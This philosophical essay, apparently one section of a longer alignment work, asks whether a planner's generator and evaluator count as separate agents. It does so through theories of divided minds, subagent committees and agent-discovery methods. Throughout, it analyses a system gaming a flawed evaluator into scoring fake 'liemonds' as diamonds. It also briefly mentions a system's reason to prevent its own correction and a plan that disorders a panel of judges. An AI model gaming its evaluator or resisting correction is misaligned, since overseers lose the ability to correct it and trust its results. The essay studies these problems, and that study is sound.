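Byrnes would build machines whose parts have different goals. Some philosophers and psychologists think people already have such parts, and have had to explain what separates one part of a mind from another and when a part counts as an agent. Their explanations give several ways to decide whether a plan generator is an agent, a rival of the evaluator or neither.

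### Causes that are not reasons

In his 1982 essay *Paradoxes of Irrationality*, collected in *Problems of Rationality* (2004), the American philosopher Donald Davidson asked how someone can knowingly act against his better judgment. He adapted his main example from Freud. A man walking in a park trips over a branch, decides it might hurt somebody and throws it into a hedge. On the tram home, it occurs to him that the branch may stick out of the hedge. He judges that, all things considered, going back isn't worth the time and trouble, but he goes back anyway.

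The man's reason to go back is to remove a danger. He also has a principle that he should do whatever he judges best overall. On Davidson's analysis, the desire to move the branch affects him twice. He first weighs it against other considerations and decides that they outweigh it. Then it makes him ignore his principle. The desire is a reason to move the branch but no reason to think the principle is wrong, so it causes something it doesn't justify. Wishful thinking is a simpler case. A young man believes he has shapely calves because he would like to have them, although his wish is no evidence that he does.

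A mental cause that isn't a reason for its effect is hard to explain within one mind. If we treat a desire as a blind force, like a blow to the head, its effect isn't irrational, and if we treat it as a good reason, its effect is rational. Such causes are easy to explain between two people. Someone who wants a neighbor to come into his garden grows a beautiful flower there, and the neighbor comes in to look at it. The gardener's wish caused the visit but wasn't the neighbor's reason for it. Davidson concluded that to explain irrationality, we have to suppose that a single mind has parts that can affect each other in the same way.

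Each part is a group of beliefs, desires and other attitudes that fit together better than the attitudes of the whole person do. The boundary between two parts falls where an attitude in one causes an attitude in the other without being a reason for it. The same attitude can belong to both parts. A part need not be a little person, watching the other parts or making plans against them, because its existence depends only on which attitudes are reasons for which.

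To apply this to a planner, we can ask whether a plan gives the evaluator a reason, by the evaluator's own standards, for the score. The liemond plan does, so there is no boundary between the generator and the evaluator. The evaluator forecasts a hundred liemonds and counts them as diamonds, which makes the score 100. Evaluation-child's plan to scribble on a blackboard and tilt his head gets a rating of ten million. Scribbling isn't a reason to think he is working hard, even by his mother's standards, so exploits of this kind do mark a boundary.

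Davidson also requires the cause to have content, as a wish does, which rules out events such as a bird flying past. A child who expects the scribbles to fool his mother's judgment has a thought with content, but a random number generator that produces the same scribbles does not. The same plan with the same score would therefore indicate a divided mind if a thought like the child's caused it, but only bad luck if it was generated at random.

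The test has a gap that Davidson pointed out. Someone who hums a tune to remember a name has a mental cause that isn't a reason for its effect, but he isn't being irrational. Neither is someone who sets out to change one of his own desires. His reasons come from outside that desire and don't count as reasons by its standards, so the case closely resembles irrationality. The test therefore can't distinguish an exploit from a repair in the diamond system. If the system consulted a jeweler and stopped counting liemonds, the evaluator's old standards wouldn't justify the change.

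The test also may not apply to machines at all. Davidson thought that a creature has beliefs and reasons only if it has a history of dealing with other speakers and with objects they share. He would probably have said that the diamond system represents information but doesn't believe anything. If so, we can use his idea of a part only as an analogy.

### Whether irrationality requires parts

Other philosophers accept that a desire can cause something it doesn't justify but deny that this divides the mind. Henden, in *Weakness of Will and Divisions of the Mind* (2004), points out that the gardener's wish affects the neighbor indirectly, through the flower. The man's desire to move the branch could also act indirectly, by first making him ignore his principle. This longer chain of causes would explain the case without dividing his mind.

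*Davidson on Irrationality and Division* quotes and disputes an even simpler explanation from John Heil. A person can rank a desire low and still be strongly moved by it, because a desire's strength doesn't always match its rank. On Heil's view, explaining why someone insults a student against his better judgment doesn't require a second department of the mind.

The patched diamond system from the one-agent view is a mechanical version of this. Its evaluator still ranks liemonds highest, but its planner has learned never to consider them, so it makes diamonds. We could call the planner and the evaluator two parts with different tendencies, or we could say, with Heil, that one system has a ranking that doesn't fully control what it does. Both descriptions predict that the system will make diamonds.

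Henden compares Davidson's idea of a part with those of Sebastian Gardner and David Pears, and each idea fits a different kind of generator. Gardner's parts form around lasting goals and exist whether or not they cause anything irrational. Pears's parts can plan. For example, a part that favors a forbidden pleasure might distract the rest of the mind from the reasons against it, or invent reasons for it.

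| Philosopher | What makes something a part | How long it lasts | Generator that would qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | It causes something that it doesn't justify | As long as the irrational episode | One whose plan raises the score without supporting it |
| Gardner | Its attitudes hold together around a goal | Indefinitely | One that training has given a lasting aim of high scores |
| Pears | It plans how to get its way | Longer than the irrational episode | One that models the evaluator and looks for its flaws |

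Minimally defined, an agent is something that picks options for their expected results. Pears's parts of the mind clearly meet this definition and Gardner's may, but Davidson's theory doesn't require its parts to.

### The homunculus objection

An old objection to parts that plan and deceive is that they are homunculi and explain nothing. The philosopher Jerry Fodor jokingly explained how a man ties his shoes by saying that a little man inside him follows a rulebook for tying shoes. We would then have to explain how the little man does it. Saying that the diamond system chose liemonds because its planner wanted a high score has the same problem, because if we don't understand wanting in the whole system, we don't understand it any better in the planner.

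The usual reply is that the parts can be simpler than the whole. Figdor, in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, quotes the philosopher William Lycan's version, in which a team of homunculi does the work and each is "more specialized and less talented" than the person. Daniel Dennett gave a similar account in 1978 and quotes it at length in *Competition in the brain* (2008). A programmer divides a task among evaluators, rememberers, overseers and the like. Each of these consists of less clever parts, and so on until the remaining jobs, such as picking the larger of two numbers, are easy enough for a machine.

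The diamond system can be broken down in this way. It chooses a plan by proposing, forecasting, counting and comparing, and the comparison is the same job as in Dennett's example. A program compares the best score so far with the next one and keeps the larger. Nothing in that step wants liemonds. If the generator draws plans at random, nothing in the generator wants them either, and a single round of analysis eliminates all the homunculi.

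A clever generator takes longer to analyze because it may be able to do much of what the whole system does. The general-purpose planner on the tool view even calls itself to solve part of a problem. Figdor argues that there is nothing wrong with finding the same ability in a whole and in its parts, though this looks like cheating by the standard of the usual reply. For example, a machine can lift boxes using an engine whose camshaft lifts valve covers. Scientists have also applied Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's mathematical model of learning both to animals and to groups of neurons inside them.

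On her account, the answer depends on whether we have an independent way to recognize the ability. We can use the equations for angular momentum to determine whether a planet is rotating, and we can do the same for an atomic nucleus. If we had a similar test for agency, we could apply it separately to the generator and to the whole system. Both might pass, and the whole system's passing wouldn't count against the generator's.

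Dennett later changed his mind about part of his reply. He had pictured the homunculi as a committee with clear lines of reporting. That picture suits a computer, where every circuit gets electricity whether or not it does anything useful. By 2008, he thought that neurons compete for energy and influence, so even single cells in a brain have something at stake. He suggested that this difference is why people feel that a computer couldn't care about anything. Gesell and De Brigard (2018) suggest that his further revision of the theory in a 2017 book may matter more than he recognized.

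If he is right about neurons, a brain may have rivalries at its lowest level that the diamond system lacks. The system's generator gets the same power whether the evaluator accepts or rejects a plan, so any rivalry between the two would have to come from how engineers trained them.

### Parts by function, by time and by feeling

Psychological theories of the divided mind disagree about where the divisions fall. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, divided the mind by function. He imagined a child's mind with a part called Builder that makes towers out of blocks. Builder calls on other parts to find a place for the tower, add blocks and decide when the tower is high enough. The part that adds blocks calls on others to find, get and place them. Builder itself only switches other parts on and off, but together with everything it calls on, it seems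 to know how to build a tower. Minsky called the single part an "agent" and the working group an "agency," so his agents are much less capable than the ones this debate is usually about.

On Minsky's approach, the question of whether the generator knows how to make liemonds has two answers. The generator alone may only produce lists of actions, but together with the forecasting and counting parts, it knows which of those actions lead to a high score.

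His parts can also conflict. Builder competes with a part that knocks the tower down, and both belong to a larger part called Play, which competes with hunger and sleep. If Builder and its rival conflict for too long, Play weakens and the child goes off to eat. The diamond system has no larger part that would lose its place if the generator and the evaluator worked badly together, though the engineers might stop running the machine.

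The psychiatrist George Ainslie divided people by time. In *Breakdown of Will* (2001) and earlier work, he argued that people discount future rewards *hyperbolically*, so that a reward $A$ at a delay of $D$ is now worth

$$\frac{A}{1 + kD},$$

where $k$ measures impatience. Suppose $k$ is 1 per day, and someone can have a reward of 5 on Friday or a reward of 10 on Sunday. On Monday, four days before the smaller reward, the two are worth 1 and about 1.43, so she plans to wait. On Friday they are worth 5 and about 3.33, so she takes the smaller one. They are equally attractive on Thursday. Monday's self and Friday's self want different things, although neither has made a mistake about what the rewards are.

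Ainslie treats these successive selves as bargainers. If the same choice comes up every week, Friday's self may see today's decision as a precedent for later Fridays. With the numbers above, giving in looks better if only today is at stake, but waiting looks better once she believes her choice will settle at least fourteen Fridays, including this one. In his theory, willpower is such a bargain, and one lapse threatens it by giving later selves less reason to cooperate.

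These selves are agents by almost any standard, since each is a whole person at a particular time. But they are a poor model for a generator and an evaluator, which work on the same choice at the same time. A frozen evaluator gives the liemond plan a score of 100 both today and next week, so the system has no earlier self that would have preferred diamonds. If the engineers corrected the evaluator, the system would have a later self that regretted the liemonds, and its earlier self would have had a reason to prevent the correction.

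In his series *Multiagent Models of Mind*, begun in 2019, Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI and psychology, divides the mind partly according to feelings. He combines the theory that brain processes compete to place information in a shared workspace, where the rest of the brain can use it, with Internal Family Systems, a form of therapy that treats a person's conflicting impulses as parts with protective purposes. To show that the therapy doesn't require little people inside the head, he describes an imaginary robot that stores memories of past disasters. Some of its subsystems steer it away from anything similar, and others take drastic measures if it is reminded of a disaster anyway.

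Such a robot could fool itself without any part of it intending to. If looking at a failing project brings back a painful memory, a protective subsystem may keep the evidence out of the workspace, and the evaluator then gives the project too high a score. This resembles the case of the man who tells himself that buying a gold laptop will help the economy. It differs from the liemond case, in which the evaluator has all the relevant information and still counts wrongly.

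### Actions that come from the whole

Some philosophers hold that an action belongs to an agent only if the agent as a whole performs it, so finding parts inside an agent does not settle which part, if any, is the agent. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard uses the example of people whose brain hemispheres surgeons have separated. In some experiments, the two halves seem unaware of each other. If each half sent its own signals to the limbs, the two sides of the body would try to do different things, and neither half would get anything done. The halves have to settle on one course of action because they share one body.

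Korsgaard thinks sharing a body is not quite enough to make a person one agent. When people deliberate, they think of themselves as choosing among their desires on a principle they regard as their own, rather than just waiting to see which desire wins. She compares a person with a state. A nation is a group of people with a common history, but it becomes a state only when it adopts a constitution, which gives certain decisions the authority of the whole. Groups that do this are also agents, so agents come in different sizes.

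Korsgaard (2008), in *Self-constitution in the ethics of Plato and Kant*, contrasts the "Constitutional Model" with a "Combat Model," in which reason and passion fight for control and whatever a person does is only the result of some force inside him winning. In the Constitutional Model, a movement counts as his action because it comes from the whole of him, through a constitution that gives reason and passion different jobs.

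The two-party view of exploits is a Combat Model in which the generator wins. The diamond system also has something like a constitution, under which the generator proposes plans, the evaluator scores them and the system adopts the one with the highest score. The liemond plan went through these three stages in the proper order, so by that standard it is an act of the whole system, much as a foolish law is still an act of the state that passed it. Turner and Baker also describe a plan that disorders the minds of a panel of judges. That plan is harder to attribute to the whole system, because it gets its score by stopping the judges from doing their job.

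But the diamond system meets only half of Korsgaard's conditions. It has one body, or at least one budget, and a rule for deciding how to use it. It has no attitude toward the rule, so it doesn't regard the rule as its own. A defender of the one-agent view can say that the system is just a simpler agent than a person, while a strict Kantian would say that it isn't an agent and that only the engineers act.

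Garnett's *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency* (2011) illustrates Korsgaard's distinction between a part acting and the whole acting with a political example. A Canadian pundit who demands that Iran stop its nuclear program speaks only as one citizen. When the foreign minister makes the same demand, Canada makes it, because the country's rules give the minister that role. But Garnett doubts that acting as a whole requires the kind of principle Korsgaard has in mind. In an example he takes from Harry Frankfurt, a mother decides that she has most reason to give her child up for adoption, then finds that she can't bring herself to sign the papers. She acts on one particular desire, against the principle she had reasoned from, yet her decision seems as fully hers as any could be.

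He also asks how a person can step back from her desires but not from her principles. She could view her principle as one more force at work in her, then view the higher principle she used to judge it the same way, and so on. In practice, people stop reflecting at some point and act on whatever they still identify with. The diamond system stops at the evaluator because its engineers gave it nothing further to consult.

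In *The Bounds of Agency* (1997), Carol Rovane argues that agents need not match human bodies one to one. She thinks nature doesn't determine in advance how many persons there are, because a person exists wherever there is a commitment to make all the thoughts within some point of view fit together rationally. Several human beings could share such a commitment and form one person, and a single human being could contain several persons if different parts of his life each had their own commitment.

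On her account, we count the agents in the diamond system by looking for efforts to remove inconsistencies and checking how far those efforts reach. The engineers make such an effort when they compare the heap of liemonds with what they wanted and start to rewrite $E$, but the generator and the evaluator make none. A more capable planner that noticed and resolved a conflict between two of its forecasts would be a better candidate for being an agent. If it did the same for conflicts between its forecasts and the evaluator's ratings, the planner and the evaluator would have begun to merge.

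### The part that people take themselves to be

When people describe their own lapses, they often side with one part of themselves against another, as when someone says that his appetite got the better of him. In *The Active Self*, an essay from a series on how people picture their own minds, Byrnes explains why such descriptions are poor evidence about which part acted.

Byrnes starts his explanation with how brains learn to predict things. A rock in the hand soon becomes completely predictable, while a live mouse keeps surprising anyone who watches it. People learn from cases like the mouse to see some things as having a spark of their own, which Byrnes calls "vitalistic force." If they can't predict a creature's movements but can predict where the movements will lead, they see it as wanting that result. For example, someone watching a man reach for a mug can't foresee every motion of his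 hand, but can foresee that he will drink the coffee.

When people apply the same habit to their own minds, the result is what Byrnes calls the *Active Self*. An attractive idea comes to mind, planning starts, and the steps of the plan are surprising although its goal is not. People attribute this to an inner entity that wants things and makes decisions. Byrnes argues that the planning and decisions are real but that no such entity exists in the brain. People in some cultures have located the Active Self in the chest or the belly, and some people report that it disappeared after long meditation.

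Whether people assign a motive to the Active Self depends on how they feel about having it. Byrnes imagines someone who is trying to quit smoking and knows there is a cigarette at the bottom of his father's bag. He takes everything out, gets the cigarette and puts everything back, which requires foresight and several steps in the right order. He would take credit for using the same skill to fetch his running shoes, but he may say he wasn't himself when he got the cigarette, because he doesn't like to think of himself as someone who wants one.

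When a person says that a clever rationalization fooled *him*, he is telling us which motives he accepts as his own. The planning that produced the rationalization may have run on the same machinery as the planning he is proud of. Byrnes's theory also suggests why a planning module looks like an opponent. The builders of a deep tree search can predict that it will reach high scores but not which moves it will make, and this combination leads people to see it as wanting something. Their impression would be equally strong whether the search had a model of the evaluator's flaws or only compared numbers.

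### A committee whose members must all agree

None of these theories gives a method for inferring a system's parts from its choices. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, proposed one in *Why Subagents?* (2019). He imagines an agent that prefers any topping to plain cheese pizza and likes pepperoni and mushroom together best. But it won't trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse.

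The agent has *incomplete preferences*, meaning that it prefers neither option to the other and keeps what it has. An indifferent agent would instead swap back and forth as long as swapping was free. A single utility function, which assigns each option one number for how good it is, can't capture this behavior. The behavior also doesn't let anyone exploit the agent by leading it in circles, since the agent never pays to return to the option it started with.

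Wentworth showed that a committee with two members reproduces it. One member cares only about pepperoni, the other only about mushrooms, and the committee accepts a trade only if neither member objects. If we write each pizza as a pair of utilities, plain cheese is $(0, 0)$, pepperoni $(1, 0)$, mushroom $(0, 1)$ and the combination $(1, 1)$. Going from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ harms nobody. Going from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$ harms the first member, who vetoes it. In general, the committee moves from $x$ to a different option $y$ only if

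$$u_i(y) \ge u_i(x) \quad \text{for every member } i,$$

where $u_i$ is the utility function of member $i$. Any preferences over a finite set of options fit some such committee, provided that they contain no cycles. The smallest number of members that will do is the *order dimension* of the preferences, which is two for the pizzas.

The model also covers agents whose preferences depend on how they reached their current state. Wentworth's main example is a financial market. Traders' shares of the wealth change as they trade, so the same prices can lead to different choices later. The market as a whole needn't have a utility function, even if every trader does. He guessed that people are similar, and that a complete scan of a brain would reveal several optimizers negotiating with each other.

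Readers of *Why Subagents?* questioned how literally to take the committee. One thought that a majority of subagents might be enough for many decisions in the brain. Another suggested that some subagents are strong enough to block a particular decision, and that they look like a committee that needs unanimity if we ignore the rest. A more basic objection is that an agent without subagents may also lack a preference, because it has too little information or time. The committee describes which trades the agent accepts, but it may not describe anything inside the agent.

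Judged by its choices, a system made of a generator and an evaluator is a committee with a single member, even though a plan needs both a proposal and a high score. A committee member compares each new option with the current one and objects if it is worse by their own standard. The generator makes no such comparison. It can block liemonds as effectively as a veto would by never proposing them, but once it has proposed a plan, it has no further influence. The evaluator doesn't veto either, because it ranks every plan it receives. Among the proposed plans, the system has a definite preference between any two with different scores, so its preferences have an order dimension of one.

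A real committee would have protected the engineers. Suppose one member judges plans by $E$ and the other by $V$. Both approve a move from plan 1 to plan 2, because each rates ten diamonds above eight. The second member vetoes a move from either plan to the liemonds, because $V$ rates them at zero. But someone has to supply $V$, and engineers who could do that would have little need for $E$.

### Why the committee might not last

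Four years later, Wentworth withdrew part of his claim. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell credit the alignment researcher Nate Soares with persuading Wentworth that such a committee can do better by its own members' standards if the members make a contract in advance. Wentworth had become interested again because Elliott Thornley had proposed using incomplete preferences to build AI systems that don't resist shutdown.

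Their example uses themselves as the committee. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. David likes anchovy best of the three and John likes it least, with these utilities:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John vetoes any trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any trade from anchovy to pepperoni, so they sometimes get stuck with mushroom when both would rather have pepperoni. In the contract, each gives up his veto.

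For example, suppose they start with mushroom or anchovy, with equal chances, and get one offer, equally likely to be anchovy or pepperoni. Without the contract, they end up with mushroom a quarter of the time, pepperoni a quarter of the time and anchovy half the time. With it, pepperoni replaces mushroom, so they get pepperoni half the time and anchovy still half the time. David's expected utility rises from 2.25 to 2.5, and John's from 1.75 to 2.

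If they start with anchovy three times out of four, David would lose too much anchovy under the same contract. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by having David agree to draw lots when they sign, so that he gives up his veto with a probability of only one third. The amount of anchovy then stays the same, pepperoni again replaces the mushroom, and each of them gains 0.125. Wentworth and Lorell argue that committee members have a reason to keep making such contracts until the committee behaves like an agent with one utility function.

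The contract works whenever a system prefers $B$ to $A$ but has no preference between a third option $C$ and either of them. The imaginary diamond committee has this pattern, with plans 1 and 2 as $A$ and $B$ and the liemonds as $C$. Its members could agree to allow a move from eight diamonds to liemonds in return for allowing a move from liemonds to ten diamonds. With the odds in the first pizza example, this would raise the expected number of real diamonds from 4.5 to 5, so the member who uses $V$ would gain by giving up the veto that had kept liemonds out.

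Wentworth and Lorell list several weak points in the argument. The members think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, which is odd unless a designer or training process sets up the contract for them. The argument also assumes that the members agree about which offers to expect. Some researchers have since replied that an agent can keep incomplete preferences and still avoid bad sequences of trades if it remembers which options it has turned down.

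The greatest difficulty for an actual planner is that contracts need parties who can make them, and an evaluator that returns a number for each plan can't promise to return a different one. Engineers could train the generator and evaluator together until they worked as one, but the result would have whatever utility function the training favored, which could be $E$ with all its flaws.

### Agents made of agents

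Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, thinks the relation between a whole agent and the agents inside it needs its own mathematical theory. Game theory describes agents that deal with each other as separate players. Kulveit's *hierarchical agency* concerns agents at different levels, such as a country and its citizens, where the larger agent consists of the smaller ones and may shape what they want. The larger agent doesn't have to be the more capable one. For example, each member of a university's Tea Appreciation Society is far more capable than the society.

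Kulveit expects this to apply to the first AI systems with general human-level abilities about as well as it applies to human minds. A critic replied that it applies badly to both. The critic thinks the idea of a mind made of agents is more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists, and that AI systems built around language models will have components that do different things but have little agency of their own. We could still call the components agents, but we would learn little from it. The diamond evaluator supports the critic, since we can predict everything it does from its list of ratings. A generator that studies the evaluator supports Kulveit better, as does Shah's example of a company that tries to make money even though its employees mostly don't have that goal.

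Su Hyeong Lee, Risi Kondor and Richard Ngo worked out one mathematical version in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025). They represent each agent $i$ as a probability distribution $P_i$ over outcomes, which stands for its goals as well as its expectations. An outcome $o$ is worth $\log P_i(o)$ to the agent, so it likes the outcomes to which it gives high probability. Several agents combine into one by multiplying their probabilities:

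$$P(o) \propto \prod_i P_i(o)^{w_i},$$

where the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. A member benefits from joining if the combined distribution gives it a higher expected value than its own distribution would:

$$\sum_o P(o) \log P_i(o) > \sum_o P_i(o) \log P_i(o).$$

Lee, Kondor and Ngo proved that the members can't all benefit at once if there are only two possible outcomes, or if the agents combine by taking an ordinary average of their probabilities. With three or more outcomes, they sometimes can. Suppose one agent gives three outcomes probabilities of 0.08, 0.90 and 0.02, and another gives them 0.02, 0.90 and 0.08. With equal weights, the combination is about 0.04, 0.92 and 0.04. Each agent's expected value rises from about −0.375 to −0.360 because the middle outcome, which both like, becomes more likely.

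A generator and an evaluator can combine in the same way. Suppose the generator gives the two diamond plans a probability of 0.495 each and liemonds 0.01, as a planner trained in mines might. Suppose the evaluator uses the sampling formula from the one-agent view with $T$ at 10, which gives liemonds a probability of 0.9998. With equal weights, the combined system makes liemonds about 87% of the time. The generator's expected value falls from about −0.7 to −4.1, and the evaluator's falls from almost zero to about −1.2. Both lose by combining, so by this standard they do not form a compound agent that all its members would welcome.

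That calculation treats the generator's habits as its goals. If we instead take its goal to be whatever earned it rewards in training, its distribution should match the evaluator's. The combination would then be identical to each of them, and neither would gain or lose. We can use the mathematics to determine whether two agents form a third only after we have decided what each of the two is trying to do.

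## Whether tests can settle how many agents there are

No record of the plans a system carries out, however long, can show how much the generator and the evaluator each contributed to choosing them. Watching those choices is therefore not enough to find out what each part is trying to do.

Suppose the generator draws plan $p$ with probability $G(p)$, and the evaluator accepts it with a probability proportional to $e^{E(p)/T}$. After a rejection, the generator draws again. As in the earlier sampling formula, scores matter more when $T$ is small. The system then carries out plan $p$ with probability

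$$P(p) = \frac{G(p)\,e^{E(p)/T}}{\sum_q G(q)\,e^{E(q)/T}}.$$

Now take any function $f$ that gives each plan a number, and move it from the evaluator to the generator:

$$G'(p) \propto G(p)\,e^{f(p)/T}, \qquad E'(p) = E(p) - f(p).$$

The new generator favors plans with a high $f$, and the new evaluator marks them down to match. When we multiply the two together, $f$ cancels out:

$$G'(p)\,e^{E'(p)/T} \propto G(p)\,e^{f(p)/T}\,e^{(E(p)-f(p))/T} = G(p)\,e^{E(p)/T}.$$

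The new system therefore chooses each plan exactly as often as the old one did.

Suppose there are only two plans, mining and liemonds, which the generator proposes 99% and 1% of the time. The scores divided by $T$ are 0 for mining and $\ln 99$ for liemonds, so the evaluator accepts liemonds 99 times as readily. The weights, $0.99 \times 1$ and $0.01 \times 99$, are equal, so the system picks each plan half the time. A generator that proposed both plans equally often would do the same without an evaluator. From the choices alone, we can't tell whether the system contains two strong preferences that happen to balance or no preferences at all.

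The same move can change which part we blame for an exploit. Suppose $T$ is 10 and the diamond generator proposes plans 1 and 2 each 49.5% of the time and the liemond plan 1% of the time. The system then makes liemonds 99% of the time. The other three systems in this table, which come from different choices of $f$, do too.

| System | Chance of proposing plans 1, 2 and 3 | Scores for plans 1, 2 and 3 |
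|---|---|---|
| Flawed evaluator | 49.5%, 49.5%, 1% | 8, 9, 100 |
| Even-handed generator | 33.3% each | 1.0, 2.0, 53.9 |
| No evaluator | 0.5%, 0.5%, 99.0% | 0, 0, 0 |
| Accurate evaluator | 0.2%, 0.2%, 99.6% | 8, 10, 0 |

Setting $f$ equal to the evaluator's error, $\varepsilon(p)$, gives us the accurate evaluator. It scores every plan at its true worth, but the generator proposes liemonds so often that the evaluator's preference for diamonds hardly matters. The liemond plan is an exploit only when the evaluator is flawed, yet both systems produce liemonds at the same rate.

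Behavior doesn't limit the number of parts either. In Lee and colleagues' theory, agents combine by multiplying their probabilities, and we can split any behavior that gives every outcome some chance into as many different subagents as we like. For example, an agent that picks mining 90% of the time and one that picks liemonds 90% of the time combine, with equal weights, into a system that picks each half the time. The theory doesn't require these subagents to match anything researchers could find inside a network. Counting only the members that gain by joining doesn't help, because a member can gain overall while one of the subagents inside it loses.

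An experiment can settle the question if it changes one part and leaves the other alone. Suppose we halve $T$ in the two-plan case. The evaluator would then accept liemonds $99^2$, or 9,801, times as readily as mining, and the system would pick them 99% of the time. If there were no evaluator, halving $T$ would do nothing. But to interpret the result, we must already know that $T$ affects only the evaluator, which requires some knowledge of how the system works.

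### Splitting behavior into wants and planning

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether an AI could learn what a person wants by observing what he does. They assumed that the AI already knows his whole *policy*, meaning what he would do in every situation, so further observation can't help. The AI then has to split the policy into a reward function, which represents what he wants, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behavior. Their planner is broader than a plan generator because it includes every bias and limitation that affects how he acts on what he wants.

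Write $\pi$ for the policy, $R$ for the reward function and $K$ for the planner. A pair fits the evidence if

$$K(R) = \pi.$$

For any reward function, some planner makes this equation true, because $K$ could be a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward function is.

We can therefore explain a system that makes liemonds in several ways. It may want liemonds and plan well, as the one-agent view holds, or it may want diamonds and plan badly, which fits the tool view. It may want nothing and make liemonds out of fixed habit. Or it may hate liemonds more than anything and always do the opposite of what it wants.

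Some of these explanations seem absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we can't rule them out by preferring simpler ones, as scientists usually would. They measured the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both. Any such program contains enough information to work out the policy. With a few more lines, we can turn the policy into a planner that ignores rewards, paired with a reward function that is always zero. This empty explanation is about as short as any explanation can be. Reversing the signs of the planner and the reward function also adds almost nothing to the program's length, so we can't even tell from simplicity whether a person loves or hates what he pursues.

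Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible explanation of someone's planning is longer than an empty one because it has to describe the person's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to include facts like these. To favor it over an empty one, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. They point out that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so people must share some of these assumptions.

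The claim about simplicity depends partly on the programming language, as they acknowledge, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation was the shortest. Their result also applies only to observers who have only behavior as evidence. The diamond system's engineers can also read its code, but they can't determine from the code alone whether to treat $E$ as what the system wants or as its fallible estimate of something else it wants.

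### Changing the consequences

We could test whether a system is an agent by changing what its actions lead to and seeing whether it acts differently. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximize profit is an agent because it would charge something else if it learned that its customers were more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

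Their main example is a mouse on a row of three squares. It starts in the middle and can go left or right, but because of ice it ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so going right gives the mouse a 70% chance of getting it, and going left gives it 30%. If the experimenters start putting the cheese on the left 90% of the time, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, it will start going left. It will also switch if they change the ice so that it usually slides the wrong way.

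These experiments change rules, such as how often the cheese is on the right. Moving the cheese once without warning wouldn't help, because the mouse couldn't adapt to it. Kenton and colleagues give every variable in a system its own rule. They hold all but two of the rules fixed, vary one of those two and check whether the other changes in response.

The method then separates what an agent values from what is only a means to it. If the experimenters hand out cheese regardless of where the mouse goes, the ice no longer affects how much cheese the mouse gets. The mouse then stops adapting to the ice, which shows that its position was only a means to the cheese. By contrast, the mouse wants the cheese regardless of what the cheese leads to. The method labels the mouse's choice a decision and the cheese its utility, and assigns connected decisions and utilities to the same agent.

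### The actor and the critic

Kenton and colleagues also apply the test to an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, where systems learn from rewards. The actor chooses an action $A$, which affects the state of the world $S$, which determines the reward $R$. The critic supplies $Q$, a list of the rewards it expects from each possible action. They treat the actor as aiming to follow the critic's advice and the critic as aiming for accuracy, so the two have utilities of

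$$Y = Q(A) \quad \text{and} \quad W = -(R - Y)^2.$$

Suppose we change how actions affect the world but hold the critic's estimates fixed. The actor has no reason to act differently, because its utility is the critic's estimate, which hasn't changed. The critic, however, has reason to revise its estimates, since they no longer match the rewards. The actor therefore responds to the world only through the critic. Each has its own decision and its own utility, so the method counts two agents.

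The test counts only one agent if we leave the critic's variable $Q$ out of the model and keep the action $A$, the state and the reward $R$. When a different action becomes the most rewarding, the critic learns this, the actor adjusts to the critic's new output, and the system changes its action. Without $Q$, this looks like a single agent that chooses $A$ to get a high $R$. Kenton and colleagues consider this coarse-grained model an accurate but less detailed description of the same system.

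The test rules out some models. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had pointed out a reasonable-looking diagram that treated the critic as the only agent. When applied to this diagram, standard methods of analysis implied that the system wasn't trying to influence the state or the reward, although in any practical sense it was. The diagram fails the test because the actor adapts too.

In the diamond example, we can treat the generator as the actor, the evaluator as the critic and the number of real diamonds as the reward.

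| Plan | Actor's utility, $Q(A)$ | Critic's utility, $-(R-Y)^2$ | Single agent's utility, $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 9 | −1 | 10 |
| 3 | 100 | −10,000 | 0 |

With these estimates, each of the three candidate agents does best under a different plan. The liemond plan is worth 100 to the actor, −10,000 to the critic and 0 to the single agent.

The critic could avoid its loss by changing its estimates. If it rated the liemond plan at 0 and plan 2 at 10, the actor would choose plan 2 and the critic's utility would rise to 0. In game theory, a player makes a *best response* when no other action would give it higher utility, given what the other players do. A critic that overrates the chosen plan isn't making a best response, so an exploit can happen only when the critic's utility is lower than it could be.

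Kenton and colleagues prove that their method identifies the agents correctly if, among other conditions, every agent always makes a best response. The proof therefore doesn't cover a system in the middle of an exploit. They also give weaker conditions under which the method still finds every decision, though it may mislabel other things as decisions. A slow-learning critic could meet these weaker conditions, since it would eventually respond to what the liemonds turned out to be.

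Even a critic that makes a best response may leave the engineers with a poor plan. Suppose it rates plan 1 at 8, plan 2 at 5 and the liemonds at 0. The actor chooses plan 1 and gets eight diamonds. This matches the critic's estimate, so the critic's utility is 0, the highest possible. Correcting its estimate for plan 2, which the actor never tries, would not raise that utility. A single agent that valued diamonds and knew about plan 2 would have made ten. The coarse-grained model is therefore reliable only when the critic also rates the plans the actor doesn't try accurately enough.

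The count also depends on whether the parts have the same aim. Kenton and colleagues tried their method on a human and a robot that share one utility, and it assigned all the decisions to one agent. They regard this as an error, caused by breaking one of the method's assumptions, and hope to fix it. But the result fits the reasoning of Charles Foster, who counted a human and a grader-optimizer as two agents because their aims differed.

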